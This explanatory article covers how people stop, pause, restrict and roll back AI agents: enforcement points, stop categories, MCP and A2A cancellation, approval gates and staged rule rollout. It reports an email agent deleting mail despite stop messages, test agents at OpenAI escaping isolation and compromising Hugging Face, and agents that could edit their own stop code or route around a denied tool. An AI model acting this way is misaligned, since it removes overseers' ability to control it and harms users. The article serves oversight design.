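# Human override and emergency stop channels for AI systems

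## What an intervention channel consists of

An intervention channel is the two-way link between a running AI system and the people who supervise it. Supervisors use it to tell the system to stop, wait, do something else or return to an earlier version. The system uses it to report what it is doing, which actions await permission and whether a command took effect. Operators of factory machines, trains and chemical plants have long relied on similar links. They became a practical concern for AI with the spread of agents, systems that send email, edit files and run programs on a person's behalf, because an agent's mistake can change something before anyone has seen it.

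A small domestic case, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) dates to 23 February 2026, shows the parts of an intervention channel. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages without confirmation and kept going while she repeatedly messaged it to stop. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She ran to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted the agent, and stopped it there. It is unclear how much mail she lost, because her post describes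 mass deletion while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt.

Yue was the supervisor, and her message "stop" was the command. The acting system was OpenClaw together with the language model it called, and the return signal was what she could see of the deletions on her phone. The remaining part is the enforcement point, the place outside the model's own reasoning where a command takes effect. Her chat messages did not reach an enforcement point, and the Mac mini, which was one, was in another room.

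### The model and the agent program

A language model turns text into text. It receives a sequence of words and produces a continuation, and by itself it can no more delete an email than a printed page can. The agent program, ordinary software written by people or by other models, supplies the rest. It works in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the task, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, such as "search mail" or "delete message".
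2. The model returns text. Some of that text may be a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool.
3. The program reads the request and carries it out, using passwords and permissions that the program holds.
4. The program adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again.

Until step 3, a request to delete 500 messages from the inbox is only text. If the program doesn't execute it, the messages aren't deleted, whatever the model writes next. The natural place for an enforcement point is therefore between steps 2 and 3, though enforcement is also possible at the servers, tools and credentials.

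Yue's instruction to "confirm before acting" was in the conversation, not in the program's code. By her account, the agent lost it during compaction, when an agent program summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Compaction would not have removed a rule in the code that refused every deletion without a confirmation.

The stop orders may have failed for a different reason. openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, keeps a copy of the documentation from early 2026, which says that messages arriving during a run waited in a queue by default until the run finished. If Yue had kept that default, her orders waited until the activity they were meant to stop was over.

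OpenClaw's developers quickly changed the program so that it recognises more stop commands itself. The notes to a test version numbered for 24 February list new phrases, among them "please stop", "do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase has to be the whole message, so "Please stop deleting the ones from my bank" would still go to the model as conversation.

The default for ordinary messages has since changed too. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Command queue*, a message sent mid-run now enters that run, and the model sees it before its next decision, once any tools already running have finished. This is a real improvement for an agent that deletes messages one at a time, but it does little against a single command that deletes a whole folder, because the model makes no further decision until the folder is gone. Supervisors also have little time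 to react. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At an even rate, a supervisor who needed ten seconds to notice and react would have lost more than 4,000 of them.

### What travels down and what comes back

"Stop" is only one of the commands a supervisor may need.

| Command | Effect on the agent | In the inbox case |
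|---|---|---|
| Stop | Ends the run | Close the program on the Mac mini |
| Pause | Suspends the run so that it can resume | Hold all deletions while Yue reads the log |
| Redirect | Changes the task while the run continues | "Archive these, don't delete them" |
| Restrict | Narrows what the agent may do | Allow reading, refuse deletion |
| Revoke access | Withdraws a credential, so that other systems refuse the agent | Cancel the agent's permission at the mail provider |
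| Change version | Replaces the model, its instructions or the program, often with an earlier version (a rollback) | Return to the set-up that worked on a test inbox |

Redirection depends on the model more than the others do, because a new instruction is just more text that the model has to act on correctly. The others can work even when the model is confused or uncooperative. Revoking access also has the advantage that somebody else enforces it. If the agent had reached the inbox through a permission that the mail provider could cancel, Yue might have been able to use her phone to stop the deletions. The Mac mini would have kept running, but the provider would have refused all its requests.

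Losing contact does not belong in the table. In OpenClaw, an accepted task can continue after the user's device disconnects, so closing the app is not a way to stop it. Revoking the device's authority does affect the task, because the program checks that authority again before later actions.

The system sends the supervisor four kinds of information, including status, logs and requests for approval. Status describes the run's current condition, and it is more useful when it separates conditions that look alike from outside. OpenClaw distinguishes a session that is slow but progressing, one that is active with no recent progress, and one whose records are merely out of date. A supervisor would leave the slow session alone and might abort the stalled one. Logs record what the agent did. The program can write them more reliably than the model because it executed the actions, whereas the model's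 account of its own work is more generated text. A request for approval holds an action until the supervisor answers.

Acknowledgements are return messages about a command, and it is easy to read too much into them. When a user sends an ordinary message to an existing session, OpenClaw acknowledges it once it is stored in a database, which may be before the agent has acted on it. If an answer to an agent's question may have gone through but the confirmation was lost, OpenClaw reports the uncertainty and does not send the answer again.

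In Yue's case, the upward half of the channel worked and the downward half did not, so she could see the damage but could not stop it. The reverse happened on a much larger scale in July 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, recounts how about 1,200 agents under test at OpenAI, which were meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Until then, nobody at OpenAI had reason to use whatever means it had of halting them.

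A command can also arrive and work but be far too coarse. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which was closer to a stop than to the restriction the order called for.

### The emergency stop in engineering

Most of these problems are old. Perez notes that Congress required American railroads in 1893 to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer in the cab could control the train's speed. For machines in general, the reference is the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015). It defines an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a hazard and that a single human action triggers. The function must always be available and must override every other function in every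 operating mode, but it must not impair other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. Once triggered, it stays in effect until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must permit a restart without causing one.

Yue's chat messages meet almost none of these requirements. She had to repeat herself, and her orders did not override anything. OpenClaw's current "interrupt" setting comes closer, because a new message aborts the active run and the old task does not resume when the program's central process restarts. But OpenClaw then immediately starts work on the new message, so the setting has no equivalent of the button that stays pressed in.

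ISO also asks designers to specify what each button stops, which it calls the "span of control". The default is the whole machine. Narrower spans are allowed where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily, provided that people can tell which button controls what. The same choice arises in agent software. In OpenClaw, an abort can target one run or a whole session. A session abort cancels the tasks the requester has authority over, first the waiting ones and then the active ones. This order keeps queued tasks from starting while the active ones are being cancelled.

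Two other clauses of the standard are harder to apply to AI agents. The first is that the operator should not have to think about the consequences before pressing the button. This is reasonable for a lathe, whose designers have already worked out how it comes to rest. It is much harder to achieve for an agent halfway through moving a company's records, because stopping it may do damage unless someone has designed a safe state for it. The second is that an emergency stop should complement guards and never replace them. If an agent can delete 48,000 files before its supervisor finds the right window, narrowing its permissions is more important than improving the stop button.

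How a machine stops is the business of a companion standard, IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It distinguishes three stop categories.

A Category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls this an uncontrolled stop. For an AI agent, the equivalent is killing the program's process or switching off its server. This is quick and doesn't rely on the software to stop itself, but it may leave a file half written.

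In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the machine brakes in a controlled way, and goes off once it is at rest. An agent program stopping this way would refuse new tool requests, finish or cancel the current one, record the task's progress, and only then shut down and give up its credentials.

Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes a robot arm that stops without leaving its planned path and keeps its drives powered. For an agent, this is a pause in which the program waits before the next action and keeps the conversation, the server and the passwords so that it can continue.

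*Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, says that categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency but category 2 is only for changes of operating mode. The reasoning applies at least as well to agents, because a paused agent still has all its access and a software fault or stray message could restart it. Pausing suits a supervisor who wants to read the log or answer a question, but one who believes the agent is doing harm should also want its credentials revoked.

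The analogy fails for in-flight actions, those already sent when the stop arrives. Cutting the power to a press ends the dangerous motion, but an agent acts largely on other people's computers, where in-flight actions continue. For example, killing the process on the Mac mini does not cancel a deletion that the mail provider has accepted.

### Interruptibility and the "kill switch"

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses the term "interruptibility" for the property that intervention channels are meant to provide. An agent is interruptible if its human operators can safely pause it, redirect it, stop it and reverse its actions at any moment, and if it cannot tamper with their means of doing so. Reversal, which ISO 13850 does not require of an emergency stop, is the most demanding of these conditions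 because some actions cannot be undone. The rules for presses and conveyor belts have no equivalent of the tampering clause, since those machines do not change their own wiring. An agent with permission to run programs on its host might well be able to edit the settings that govern it.

The document's main advice to developers is therefore to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. A stop that depends on the model reading a message and acting on it works only while the model works, which is a poor assumption in an emergency. OpenClaw's list of stop phrases partly follows this advice, because the program matches the phrase without relying on the model, but that program is still part of the agent and runs on the agent's machine. The Consensus also reports OpenClaw-specific advice to run kill switches on separate infrastructure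 that the agent cannot alter. Interruptibility is distinct from corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction, and is meant for cases where that disposition is absent or in doubt.

Newspapers and parliaments usually use the term "kill switch", which suggests a single device. But the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, as Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. The specialists Hall interviewed disagree about the term. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, considers a local cut-off technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute finds the metaphor reductive.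 They are partly talking about different situations. Unplugging a cable works where the defenders know which machine the system is running on and control that machine, and Vermeer calls a cut-off on a global scale almost impossible.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "kill switch" to cover interventions at many levels, from chips and data centres to networks and software. Each level has its own owner, who may not be the model's developer. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, or blocking one network address or many. Anyone about to order a shutdown therefore has to find out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach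 them, and how to verify afterwards that it worked.

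## Stopping an agent that is running

A supervisor who presses stop rarely knows which step of its loop the agent has reached, but that step determines what the command can still prevent. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and its next job is to send €4,000 to a supplier. The stop command can arrive at any of five points.

1. During the model call, the agent program is waiting for text. It can close the connection and discard whatever arrives, and no money moves. The exception is a tool that the model's provider runs on its own servers during the call, as some providers do with web search, because the program can't intercept it.
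2. Once the model has returned a request to pay, the program can refuse to carry it out. The money still hasn't moved, and the supervisor can read exactly what the agent was about to do. If the run is to resume later, the program should add the refusal to the conversation, or the model may continue as if the invoice were paid.
3. During execution, the request is on its way to the bank or already there. The program can kill a tool that runs on its own computer, but it can only ask the bank to cancel.
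4. When the result comes back, the payment is complete. A stop now prevents only later actions, though the supervisor at least knows how this one ended.
5. Just before the next model call, nothing is in progress. This is the cleanest place to pause, because the program can save the conversation and continue from it days later.

A model can also request several actions in one reply, and the program may run them all at once. The program should check for a stop command before every action, because if it checks only before each model call, all ten payments in a ten-payment reply will go out.

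### Telling the model and blocking the action

A payment goes through only if the model requests it, the program executes the request, any gateway in between forwards it, and the bank accepts the agent's credential. A message telling the model to stop affects only the first step. The model may follow the message, misread it or, as probably happened with the inbox in February, receive it too late. An enforced stop blocks one of the other steps, so the payment fails whatever the model outputs, even if the model describes the request as urgent or a fraudster planted it in an invoice.

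The model's own caution is a weak substitute. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark of agents that plan physical tasks, in which even the most safety-conscious system rejected only 10% of hazardous tasks. Refusing a dangerous task is different from obeying a stop order, and newer models may do better. Still, Perez draws a similar conclusion from the theoretical work on shutdown, arguing that if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, the law should look to permissions that limit the agent beforehand and to outside layers that don't need its cooperation.

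There are three main places to enforce a stop, and they cover different things.

The agent program is the most precise place to stop a run, because it tracks which step the run has reached. But its stop code runs in the same process as the rest of the agent, so if the program hangs, the stop may hang too. An agent that can edit files on its own machine might also change the stop code.

A tool gateway is a separate service that agents' tool requests pass through. It can refuse requests from an agent program that has hung or malfunctioned, and one rule can cover a hundred agents. However, it can't block requests that bypass it. For example, an agent with a command line and the bank password could contact the bank directly.

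The credential service, which issues the agent's passwords and access tokens, can close that route too by revoking them, because the bank refuses a revoked credential however the request arrives. Revocation can take several minutes to work, though, because some services accept a token until it expires.

Messaging the agent is still useful once the block is in place. The supervisor can ask what it has done so far or have it draft a note to the suppliers, because the safety of the money no longer depends on how it responds.

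### Handlers and approval gates

Developers put most of their controls between the model's request and its execution. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a fairly complete set of these controls. According to its *Interventions* documentation, developers write small pieces of code called handlers, which the toolkit runs before the agent's loop starts and before and after every model call and tool call. Each handler returns one of five decisions.

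| Decision | Effect | For the €4,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The operation continues | The request goes to the bank |
| Deny | The toolkit blocks the operation and skips the remaining handlers | The bank never sees the request |
| Guide | The toolkit cancels the operation and gives the model feedback for another attempt | The model has to add an invoice number |
| Confirm | The agent pauses until a person answers | The finance manager approves or refuses |
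| Transform | The handler changes the content, and the operation continues | The handler removes a personal tax number from the payment note |

A confirm decision is available only before a tool call, and a deny decision made after the call only produces a warning. If the call sent a payment, for example, a handler can still change what the model reads about it, but the bank has already received the instruction.

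Denying a single call also does not stop the agent. The model sees the reason for the refusal and tries something else, which is useful for correcting a small mistake but risky if the whole task is wrong. An agent denied its "delete file" tool might delete the file from a command line instead. To end the run, a developer could store a stop flag where the agent cannot write to it, and add a handler that denies every model call and tool call while the flag is set.

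Strands Agents offers three settings for what happens if that handler fails, perhaps because it cannot reach the flag. By default, the error ends the run. The developer can instead have the error treated as a denial, or have it logged and let the run proceed. Proceeding is reasonable for a handler that only keeps records, but with a stop handler it would let the agent continue when the supervisor had lost contact with it.

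Confirmation by a person raises a practical problem, because the person may take hours to answer. Amazon's cloud division describes a way to wait in AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*:

1. The workflow reaches the payment, issues a task token (a string that identifies this particular pause) and suspends itself.
2. A queue, an email or a web request carries the token to an approval application.
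3. The application shows the reviewer the proposed payment, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences.
4. The reviewer decides, and the application returns the token with a success or failure message.
5. After a success the workflow continues. If nobody answers in time, it can move to a second reviewer or to a safe fallback, which is typically to block the payment.

The wait happens in the workflow service, so a crash of the agent program doesn't release the payment. The agent also can't approve its own request unless it has the token or the application's credentials. Waiting inside the agent is more fragile. On one of Amazon's platforms, an agent that stops answering health checks while it waits for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes, even though nobody ordered it to stop.

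A gate also needs a rule for which actions go through it, since reviewers who have to approve everything soon approve without reading. Under AWS's baseline guidance, agents may read freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and outside messages need stricter approval. Fixed rules should decide which level of approval an action needs. A language model that reads the same invoice as the agent is a poor judge of the risk, because text planted in the invoice could lead it to rate the payment as harmless. Standing approvals should be narrow enough to reflect somebody's judgement, such as "payments to this supplier up to €500", because approving "all payments" in advance removes the gate for payments.

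There is no accepted standard for such pauses. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) is one proposal, submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one author's work in progress and expires in March 2027. Under the draft, a controller outside the agent puts the session into a pending state, in which no change to the objects it governs may go ahead until a designated person decides. That person can approve, approve with constraints, redirect, terminate or defer. In one of Sato's examples, an agent is about to advance a patient's chemotherapy, and the oncologist approves the next cycle within a particular time window. The draft's weak point is its handling of unanswered requests. When time runs out, it allows the session to return to normal operation if its settings permit, so a badly configured system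 could treat the lack of an answer as consent.

Qin and colleagues tested this kind of outside control on simulated agents that direct robots. Their layer sits between the agent and the machinery, and it can allow, modify or deny each request, or escalate it to a person. For example, it lowers the force and speed limits when a robot is about to grasp an object near people. Depending on the settings, a supervisor may have to approve an action beforehand, or may be able to interrupt it at any time or take over the controls.

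Over 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Other systems that filtered requests before execution did equally well. But when conditions drifted out of bounds after an action had started, the unsafe action continued 22.2% of the time with the layer and every time without it. Even in a simulator, an action that goes wrong midway is considerably harder to catch than one that should never have started. The trials tested only the mechanism, not whether a tired supervisor would approve the right requests.

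### Cancelling work on another computer

Once a request has left the agent program, stopping it depends on the system that received it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, calls the agent's side the client and the tool's side the server. Under MCP's *Cancellation* (2026), a client withdraws a request by sending a notice with the request's number and, optionally, a reason. The server should then stop working, free its resources and send no answer. It may ignore the notice if the number is unknown, the request has already finished or the server cannot cancel that operation.

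The cancellation notice can arrive after the action is complete. Suppose the bank's server needs 300 milliseconds to make a payment. The supervisor presses stop after 250 milliseconds, and the notice takes another 100 to reach the server. By then the bank has made the payment, 50 milliseconds earlier, and its confirmation is on the way back. Under the specification, the client should ignore any answer that arrives after it has cancelled. An agent program that follows this advice could therefore record a payment as cancelled when the bank has made it. For actions with lasting effects, it would be better to log the late answer or check the account afterwards.

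A cancellation notice may not stop the work even if it arrives in time. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* guide for the Ruby programming language explains that the library never forcibly ends a tool. The tool's author must write code to check for cancellation, for instance before each item in a list. If a tool is deleting 500 messages and checks before each one, it stops almost immediately. Without the checks, it deletes all 500 and the library suppresses its response, so the client receives nothing in either case.

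Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the response stream. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, even an accidental one. In OpenClaw, by contrast, an accepted task can continue after the user's phone loses its network connection.

Long jobs are cancelled differently. Under *Tasks*, an extension of the Model Context Protocol, a server can answer a request with a task number and finish the work later. The server alone decides whether to do this. The original request is then complete, so closing the connection no longer cancels the work. Instead, the client has to send a separate command that names the task. The server must acknowledge this command, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working after the acknowledgement, and may end up completed. The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the command,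 which is convenient for the programmer but makes it harder to find out whether, for example, a payment went through.

Agents that delegate to other agents often use a different standard, Agent2Agent (A2A). According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an agent that receives a cancel command attempts the cancellation, which is not guaranteed to succeed, and replies with the task's updated state, or with an error if the task can no longer be cancelled. A cancelled task cannot restart, according to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, so any further work needs a new task. This resembles the emergency-stop rule that a reset must not restart the machine, although the client can create the new task immediately.

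Ghumare (2026) points out in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees the task's number and state but not the tools, memory or plan behind them. A "cancelled" state is therefore the remote agent's own report, which the client cannot check by looking inside the agent. If that agent is using tools through MCP, a stop has to cross two protocols, and neither guarantees that the work will end.

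Neither standard has a general command to pause a running task. An A2A task can wait for input or authorisation, but the working agent, not the supervisor, puts it into those states. To pause a remote task while reading the log, a supervisor has to withhold something the task needs, such as an approval or a credential.

### Stopping an agent that has started others

When an agent delegates work, the order in which agents are stopped matters. A parent agent can hand parts of its job to sub-agents, which may run in the same program, on another server or at another company, and stopping the parent doesn't necessarily stop them. In the Ruby library, for example, a tool may ask the client for a further model call while it works. Cancelling the tool also cancels this nested request if the tool and client communicate over HTTP, but the request runs to completion if they run on one machine and exchange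 text directly.

At the company that uses an agent to pay invoices, this parent agent has three sub-agents. One checks invoices inside the parent's own process, another sends payments from a cloud server, and the third belongs to an outside vendor and emails suppliers about due dates. The parent has also scheduled another run for 18:00. At 17:40, after payments of €4,000 and €9,000 have reached the bank, the finance manager discovers that a fraudster has altered the suppliers' account numbers.

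The obvious move is to kill the parent. The manager could instead start with the money:

1. Revoke the permission to send payments, but keep the permission to look them up and cancel them.
2. Ask the bank to cancel the two that are in flight.
3. Disable the 18:00 run.
4. Prevent the parent from starting more sub-agents, and copy its list of the existing ones.
5. Cancel each sub-agent and check that it has ended.
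6. Stop the parent.

By 18:05 the two orders have led to very different situations.

| | Parent killed first | Payments blocked first |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | Ended with the parent | Cancelled |
| Payment sender | Still paying the altered accounts | Unable to pay since step 1, then cancelled |
| Vendor's agent | Still emailing suppliers | Cancelled, by the vendor's report |
| 18:00 run | Started on time with a new parent | Disabled |
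| Two payments in flight | Probably completed, since nobody contacted the bank | Cancelled if the bank still could |

If a single credential both sends and cancels payments, revoking it first also prevents the company from recalling the two payments at the bank. The company has to separate the two permissions before anything goes wrong.

The six steps in the second order take time, and a fast agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes, but most of the protection comes from the first step. It takes one command and covers every sub-agent that uses the credential, including any the manager doesn't know about. The other steps can follow at a human pace. Chemical plants have a comparable rule. Perez notes that an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in sequence.

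Step 4 works only if the list exists. In A2A, a client can ask a server for all the tasks the client is allowed to see and filter them by conversation or state. MCP had a similar command, but the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both projects, reports that the July 2026 version dropped it. An MCP client that loses its task numbers in a crash may now have no standard way to find the tasks again, so there is good reason to follow MCP's advice to keep the numbers in durable storage. According to Ghumare, the A2A call that starts a task doesn't return by default until the task has finished or needs something. A parent waiting on that call may not yet have the number it would need to cancel the task.

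A parent agent is a poor place to keep the only list of its sub-agents, because it is the part most likely to be broken or dead when somebody needs the list. It is safer for the program to write an entry to a separate register before each sub-agent starts. The entry should contain the task's number, where it runs, which credentials it holds, who can stop it and which agent started it. Recording which agent started it lets the supervisor trace sub-agents of sub-agents. Scheduled runs need entries too, because until they start there is no process to find and kill.

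### Six places to halt a system

The supervisor discussed so far belongs to the company that runs the agent. Other parties can also stop the agent, and sometimes only they can. Perez argues that the law should require a working way to stop an agent at each of the six places where someone could halt it, from the model down to the power supply. Something survives the halt at each of these places.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What can survive a halt there |
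|---|---|---|
| The model | Its developer, or anyone who holds a copy | The agent program, its credentials and any action already sent; the program may switch to another model |
| Tool interfaces | The company running the agent, or the service behind the tool | The model and the program, which can try other tools |
| The agent program's server | The user, the company or its cloud provider | Remote sub-agents, scheduled runs elsewhere, actions in flight |
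| The model's servers | The model's provider or a cloud company | The program and the tools it can use without a model |
| Computing hardware | The data centre's operator | Copies of the model on other hardware; a program hosted elsewhere |
| Electrical power | The operator or the electricity supplier | Anything on backup power or at another site; software that restarts when the power returns |

For an ordinary fault, the tool interfaces are usually the best place to begin, because harm outside the system happens through them and a block there can be as narrow as one permission at one bank. The sites lower in the table are useful when the supervisor can't identify the agent program or no longer controls it, but they affect more bystanders. Cutting the power to a data centre to stop one invoice agent would also stop everyone else's programs there.

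Feldgoise and colleagues also emphasise that a stop at each site can be narrow or broad. At the tool interfaces, the company can refuse one kind of request or cancel all of the agent's credentials. The model's provider can block one customer's account or withdraw the model from everyone.

The right combination of measures depends on who is behind the incident and what they control. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking network addresses, restricting access to the model or blocking particular agent programs could be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and coordination among the companies responsible for them. In July, Hugging Face could defend its own servers against such agents, but it didn't know whom to ask to halt them at the source.

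## Changing a deployed system's rules and versions

Stopping one agent does little about a fault that thousands of agents share. Suppose a supplier runs the invoice agent for 2,000 companies, and fraudsters have learned to plant false bank details in invoices. Most of the agents are paying genuine bills, so the supplier would rather change what they may do while they keep working. It can act at five layers: the agents' standing instructions, the classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs, the tool permissions, the customers' accounts and the model version.

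### Five layers of restriction

| Layer | Time to take effect | Narrowest target | How to reverse it | Does the model have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Minutes to hours | One customer or one kind of task | Restore the old text | Yes |
| Classifiers | Minutes to move a threshold, weeks to train a new classifier | One subject or one known trick, with errors at the edges | Restore the old threshold or classifier | No |
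| Tool permissions | Seconds to minutes | One action, payee or amount | Restore the permission | No |
| Account access | Minutes to hours | One customer, or a group the provider can identify | Reopen the accounts | No |
| Model version | About a day for a very large service | Usually everyone who uses the model | Deploy the newer version again | No, though the replacement has faults of its own |

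Companies rarely publish how long these changes take. The figure of a day for a version change is based on ChatGPT, and the figure of weeks for a new classifier is based on Anthropic's Claude. The other figures are rough estimates.

Standing instructions, often called the system prompt, are text that the agent program places before every conversation. The supplier could add "do not pay an account whose number has recently changed" within minutes. But the instruction, like any message to the model, works only if the model follows it. Standing instructions suit problems with the model's manner, such as flattery, where an occasional lapse does little harm.

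A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks the ones it identifies as harmful. It works however the main model behaves, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", a user who finds a small gap in the classifier can usually get only other harmless requests past it. The margin also means that people doing ordinary work meet more refusals.

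Tool permissions can be much more exact, because a gateway checks facts such as account numbers and amounts. They can't stop harmful text, which the system can produce without a tool. Restricting account access is less precise, and the provider can target only characteristics it has on record. It knows a customer's account number and probably the billing country, but it may not know who is typing.

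When training has caused the fault, the remedy is to return to an earlier model version. This replaces the whole version, so its improvements are lost along with the fault, and some agents that customers have adapted to the newer model may no longer work properly.

### Getting a rule to every enforcement point

Suppose the supplier decides to refuse payments to any account number that changed in the past 30 days and has 400 tool gateways to enforce the rule.

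1. Someone writes the rule in terms a gateway can check. "Suspicious account" is too vague, but "changed in the past 30 days" works if the gateway receives the date of the last change. The rule also needs a scope and, ideally, an end date.
2. Engineers test it. Running it on last week's payments shows how many genuine bills it would have blocked. Loading it on a spare gateway shows whether the software can read it at all.
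3. An authorised person signs it with a cryptographic key, so that each gateway can check who issued the rule and that nobody has altered it.
4. The supplier gives it a version number, say 42. Gateways ignore any rule with a lower number than the one in force, so a delayed copy of rule 41 can't undo the change. For the same reason, the supplier can't go back by resending rule 41. It has to issue the old content as rule 43.
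5. A central server sends the rule to every gateway. A gateway that is restarting at that moment will miss it, so each gateway should also ask for the latest version every few minutes.
6. Each gateway applies the rule. It should load the complete new rule set before switching to it, so that no payment is subject to a mixture of old and new. The supplier also has to decide whether the rule covers payments that a person has already approved but the gateway hasn't yet sent.
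7. Each gateway reports which version it is enforcing. If 397 of them report version 42, the supplier can cut the other three off from the bank. A message that a gateway has merely received the rule is weaker evidence.

Instructions, classifiers and model versions go through much the same steps, but are sent to the servers that run the agent program or the model. Changing model versions is slow partly because a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the servers have to load it before they can answer requests.

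### What a new rule misses

Even if all 400 gateways have the new rule, some activity can continue under the old one. To save time, a gateway may look up a customer's permissions once and keep the answer for ten minutes. An agent that sends a payment every two seconds could make 300 payments before the gateway checked again. Checking more often shortens this delay, but adds work for the central server and makes every agent more dependent on it. A reasonable compromise is for the gateway to store read permissions but check payment permissions every time.

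Long sessions are harder to update. An agent that began a task on Monday may still be working on Thursday with Monday's instructions. The program can replace them at the next model call, but the model's earlier output remains in the session and may lead it back to its earlier behaviour. The program may also have tied the session to one model version so that the model doesn't change partway through the task, and a person may have given approvals on Monday that the new rule would forbid. To handle these problems, the supplier can record which versions of the rules, instructions and model each session uses, and the gateway can refuse tool requests from an outdated session until the program has renewed it.

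A developer cannot change or withdraw model weights that others have downloaded. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without contacting the developer. When OpenAI withdrew a faulty update, Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. Other parties can still restrict what such a model does, for instance by revoking the credentials of the agent that uses it.

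### Staged and immediate release

Engineers usually protect against a bad update by releasing it in stages. A small group of machines, called a canary, receives it first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. In an emergency, this leaves most machines unprotected while the engineers watch the canary.

CrowdStrike, a security company with about 29,000 customers, had separate processes for releasing software and information about new threats. Its main product, the sensor, is a program that watches a computer for attacks. CrowdStrike tried each new version of the sensor on its own machines, then released it to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could keep some of their computers one or two versions behind. Threat information went out faster because it was meant "to respond to the changing threat landscape at operational speed", as Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Blames Crash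 on Buggy Security Content Update* quotes the company. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, these updates did not go through the same internal tests and reviews as new versions of the sensor.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file by the fast route, and computers around the world crashed. The Hacker News (2024) quotes the company's statement that such content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver." Engineers produced the file by filling in fields predefined in the sensor. When the sensor read the file, it tried to read memory outside the proper bounds and could not handle the resulting error, so Windows crashed. Since part of the sensor loads early in start-up, a machine could crash again before it could download a corrected file. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), it took until 29 July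 for about 99% of the Windows sensors to be online again.

CrowdStrike has since added checks and stages to its fast route for updates. It promised to start with a canary deployment, which reaches only a small group of computers, and to monitor both the sensor and the computers' performance as the rollout widened (CrowdStrike, 2024).

A new rule for AI agents is also configuration data, so it could fail in the same way. If a malformed rule crashed all 400 gateways, every payment would either stop or go through unchecked, depending on the gateways' failure setting.

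Whether to wait for a canary depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the update is faulty, *D* the damage a faulty update does to one machine, *h* the harm an unprotected machine suffers per hour, and *t* the hours of waiting. For each machine outside the canary, waiting avoids an expected damage of *p* × *D* and costs *h* × *t*. It is therefore worthwhile as long as

*p* × *D* > *h* × *t*.

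If a fault would cost €500 per machine and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, the left side is €0.50. The engineers can then watch the canary for two days if a background threat costs each machine one cent an hour, but for only 90 seconds if an attack costs each machine €20 an hour.

The calculation assumes that the canary reveals the fault. This is reasonable for crashes, which are obvious within minutes, but much less so for subtle changes in a model's behaviour.

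Preparing an emergency rule in advance can make it safer. The supplier could write a rule that refuses all payments, send it to a test gateway every month and keep that exact file ready. Testing only the format would not be enough, since CrowdStrike's engineers were already working with predefined fields when they released their faulty update. It also makes sense to send restrictions quickly and relax them in stages, because a company can usually make a wrongly refused payment the next day but may never recover one sent to a fraudster.

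### The GPT-4o rollback

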